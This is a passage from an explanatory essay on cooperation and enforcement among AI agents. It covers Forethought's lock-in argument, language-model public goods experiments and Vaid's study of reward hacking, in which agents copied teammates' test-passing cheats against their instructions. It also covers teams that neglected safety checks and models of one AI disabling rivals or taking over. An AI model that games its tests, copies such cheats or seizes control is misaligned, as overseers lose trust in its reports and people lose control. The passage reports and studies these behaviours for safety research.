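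Bostrom describes how competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while everything people care about gradually disappears. He sees no strong reason to call this likely or unlikely. If evolution does lead there by default, he thinks only a singleton could change which kinds of beings prosper worldwide.

The writer Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He describes contests in which anyone who sacrifices something they value for an advantage beats those who don't, until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead. He hopes a single powerful AI, which he calls a Gardener, will end such contests.

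The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful reply to this worry in a December 2025 talk. Plankton compete fiercely, yet no species has eliminated the others, partly because the success of one species favours others that specialise in countering it. Human kindness and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Millidge expects AI agents to develop similar values under certain conditions, but he has doubts about whether those conditions will hold.

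| What cooperation needs | How it helps | What may differ among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can punish any one member | One agent may become far stronger than the rest |
| Gains from trade | Cheats lose valuable partners | Agents that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
| Cheating that is possible but punishable | Agents develop values that discourage it | If agents can read one another's minds, they may not need such values |
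| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer for it later | Agents may remember more and last longer than people |
| Good communication | Partners can make and adjust agreements | Agents could exchange internal states instead of words |
| Limited computing power | Rules such as "don't steal" save effort | Agents may be able to calculate exactly when cheating pays |

Power doesn't have to be exactly equal. Suppose the strongest agent has 30 units of power and nine others have 10 each. It can defeat any of them alone, but four of them together are stronger. Only an agent with more than 90 units could ignore a coalition of all the others.

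Reputation works only if agents can recognise one another. Suppose an agent earns 3 a round by cooperating. If it cheats, it earns 5 in that round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round if others recognise it as a cheat. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains 2 now and, if recognised, loses 18 in discounted future earnings. Cheating therefore raises its expected total earnings if the chance of recognition is below one in nine. An agent that can return as an apparently new copy might keep the chance below that, even if its former partners remember the offence well.

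Repeated dealings can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which adaptive programs that repeatedly dealt with one another ended up charging higher prices without an explicit agreement. Cowen saw the same risk in networks of protection agencies.

Millidge also worries that successful cooperation might lead back to a singleton. Human empires stop growing partly because rulers depend on generals and tax collectors who have ambitions of their own. An AI that sends out copies of itself would avoid much of this problem. Agents might also eventually merge into one vast mind. He hopes its values would reflect those of its members, because agents wouldn't join a mind that ignored what they cared about. But they could bargain only before joining, and a weak agent might have no good alternative to joining.

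### Institutions that could last millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could let a single institution pursue the same goal for millions of years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

First, the institution has to preserve its goal. Judges applying a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An AI-run institution could instead store a mind that understands the goal and run a fresh copy of it whenever a difficult case came up. Spare copies would protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million.

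The staff must also stay loyal to the goal. AI staff would need to learn about a changing world, and learning might change what they want. The institution could reset them often to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise them, and settle hard cases by a vote among copies that had heard the arguments in different orders. If some idea kept changing the copies' judgement, the institution could avoid that idea or, in the extreme, stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

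Finally, the institution must have no serious rivals. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else. In 2022, hardware that was probably about as powerful as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent. Using it to watch one person constantly would therefore have cost about $87,600 a year. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would reduce that to about $876.

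Forethought claims only that such an institution is feasible, and considers the second step less certain than the others. The argument also depends on people learning how to give AI systems the goals they intend, a problem researchers have not solved.

The next table applies the argument to the five ways an institution can fail.

| Failure | What an AI-run institution could do | What could still go wrong |
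|---|---|---|
| Lack of funds | Run its own power plants and factories | Nobody could cut off its funds if it did harm |
| Bribery | Use staff who want nothing for themselves | A trick that fools one copy may fool them all |
| Capture | Test its staff for loyalty to the original goal | A narrow group may have chosen that goal |
| Decay | Restore staff and records from exact copies | Learning may still change how staff understand the goal |
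| Replacement by a rival | Stop any rival from growing strong enough | Nothing better could take its place |

Leaders who never age would also remove the problem of succession, but the effect may be small. Forethought mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Foreign invasion and rebellion end many regimes first, so the argument that ageless leaders would make regimes more stable depends heavily on the absence of strong rivals.

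Extra copies of an AI judge help only if they fail independently. Suppose five judges each get 1 percent of cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if all five share a flaw, an argument that exploits it will fool them all, and adding copies won't help. A thief who had to bribe each of Hurwicz's three guards could get past three identical AI guards with a single trick. Forethought suggests using copies with different experiences, but these could still share a flaw from their original training.

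Exact copying also preserves bad goals as faithfully as good ones. Forethought considers an institution that resists every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. People could then correct mistakes, but anyone who wanted to capture the institution would have a reason to manipulate the vote.

### Which institutions language models choose

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a public goods game with rewards and punishments and one without, the same choice Gürerk's human players had faced. Seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if all cooperated fully, as in Gürerk's experiment, and 40 if all free rode.

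| Model | Choices of the version with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They contributed less than the others. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff, because it had chosen the version without sanctions. The o3-mini agents always chose sanctions but contributed only about half their tokens, so joining an institution with enforcement doesn't guarantee full cooperation.

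All the models gave more rewards than punishments, while the human players had punished more than they rewarded. A reward didn't reduce the group's total, because it only moved a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroyed tokens. But the most cooperative models met no free riders and so had little reason to punish anyone, which means their preference for rewards doesn't show how they would treat a persistent free rider.

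These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the o1-preview result comes from a single run. The experiment shows that models can differ greatly under the same rules, but it is weak evidence about how today's much more capable agents would behave.

### When a rejected cheat still spreads

An enforcer that catches a cheat may still fail to stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

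In the team conditions, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
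| An accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The note about the audit also announced a penalty for the author of the cheat, and most agents copied the cheat anyway. Because the experiment didn't fine the agents themselves, it provides little evidence of how well a real fine would deter them.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats most often. The record also shows agents a method that works, even when a cheat is labelled "rejected". An enforcement body that publishes every detail of an offence might likewise teach others how to commit it. Vaid recommends further research on whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

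Warnings worked best before the enforcer had accepted a cheat. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. If an enforcer mistakenly accepts a cheat early on, honest members' warnings about it can therefore become less effective.

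Vaid also placed one persistent cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In networks without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. With warnings from honest agents, it reached 12 percent.

Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy or a different model may therefore interrupt the spread of cheating.

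### Eight coders and a safety lead

Teams can also fail when no member tries to cheat. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. That alone brought the average to

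(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually gave less weight to safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a team's behaviour is hard to predict from how capable its members are.

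Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review one another's work, pairing each coder with a reviewer, and making the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, and written requirements alone raised it by 15. A single agent did 24 points better than an ordinary team.

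Another model then read the transcripts to find out why the teams had done worse. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but in the news task they consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models. The coders left the checking to others, as second-order free riders do, but apparently because they kept to their assigned parts rather than to save effort.

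The success of a safety lead is some evidence for putting one agent in charge of enforcement. But all the agents in a team shared a goal, and none could gain by bribing the lead or taking over the role. A lead that approved something harmful might also encourage others to copy it, as accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments. All the models came from Anthropic, so other models might respond differently.

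Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that well-behaved agents don't automatically form a cooperative society. The sepsis results support this. Their recommendation that people have a say in the values of AI institutions is harder to test in a short task.

In all these experiments, the agents worked for a few rounds or on a few tasks. They couldn't cut an enforcer's budget, leave for a rival, or make thousands of copies of themselves. The results can reveal immediate problems that a long-lived institution would face every day, such as agents copying cheats and neglecting checks, but not whether the institution's enforcement would decay over years or its agents would eventually seize control.

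### When one AI can defeat the rest

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether powerful AI would leave one dominant system or several, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first AI to become powerful enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable a second one. The second AI starts later and prepares a defence that would make it safe. The first wins if

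attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose one AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a second AI needs 10 days to prepare a defence. The second AI survives if it starts 15 days after the first, because it is ready on day 25, but loses if it starts 25 days after, because it would not be ready until day 35. A large enough lead can therefore produce a single winner even when defence is much quicker to prepare than attack.

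Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate probabilities. The first AI has a 0.3 percent chance of winning if the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with modest uncertainty about each. It is almost certain to win if the lag averages 60 days and the attack time 6. They tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a computer system while the defender has to fix nearly all of them. Heavy spending on defence could reverse this.

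Even an AI that could probably win might choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 40, and that the survivors of a failed attack would impose sanctions that leave it at −60. It will attack if its chance of victory, *p*, satisfies

100*p* − 60 × (1 − *p*) > 40

which means a chance above 62.5 percent. Without sanctions, if failure simply left it at 0, a chance above 40 percent would be enough. Sanctions deter an attacker only as long as it might fail, since nobody would be left to punish a complete victory.

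More rivals make complete victory harder. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of defeating each rival will attack if it faces only one. If it faces ten, its chance of defeating them all is only 60 percent if the outcomes are independent, so it won't attack. But if all ten run the same software, the attacker may be able to defeat them all by exploiting one flaw, and its chance could stay close to 95 percent. Several enforcers therefore protect one another only if they don't share weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note a drawback of variety: people may need different methods to make different AI systems safe.

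One tentative view is that several powerful AI systems would be safer for humanity than one. If each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant system has only that chance of being friendly, while about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. This comparison assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If all the systems learned their values in the same way, nearly all of them might turn out friendly or nearly all hostile. People could also suffer in a long war between AI systems, even if some of those systems were friendly.

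### Cheap monitoring, fast turnover and large gaps in power

Easier monitoring would help many agents check an enforcer's decisions and notice when a rival was preparing an attack. But a dominant institution could use the same technology to watch everybody else, as Forethought describes. Who benefits depends on whether enforcers have to open their own records too.

Monitoring could make an attack more likely. In the model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, AI systems that don't know who is ahead have more reason to defend themselves and less to attack. With better information, the leader would know that it could win. However, the systems in this model can't bargain. If AI systems can bargain, knowing one another's strength may help them reach an agreement without fighting.

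Institutions might also replace one another much faster. The 24 generations that a useful norm needed to spread in the New Guinea example would take two years if AI institutions replaced one another every month. Communities could learn from more failures, but they would also have less time to organise against an institution growing dangerously strong, and if it won, the variety of institutions would disappear.

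Large gaps in power are the clearest reason to expect a single enforcer. Monitoring can expose an abuse, but a coalition must still be strong enough to respond. Millidge thinks a lasting balance between several AI systems is more likely than a singleton, at least for some time, because he expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns and coalitions to form against any leader. A long lead or an easy way to disable rivals would undermine that prediction.

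An agreement between rivals would also need a way to stop the strongest one from breaking it later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a weaker AI gains little by making concessions if the stronger one can attack anyway. Forethought suggests that rivals could jointly build an AI system committed to their compromise and give it the military power to enforce it. This might prevent a war, but it would create a single enforcer. To be able to replace it, the rivals would have to keep enough force to defeat it together, but not enough for any of them to defeat it alone.
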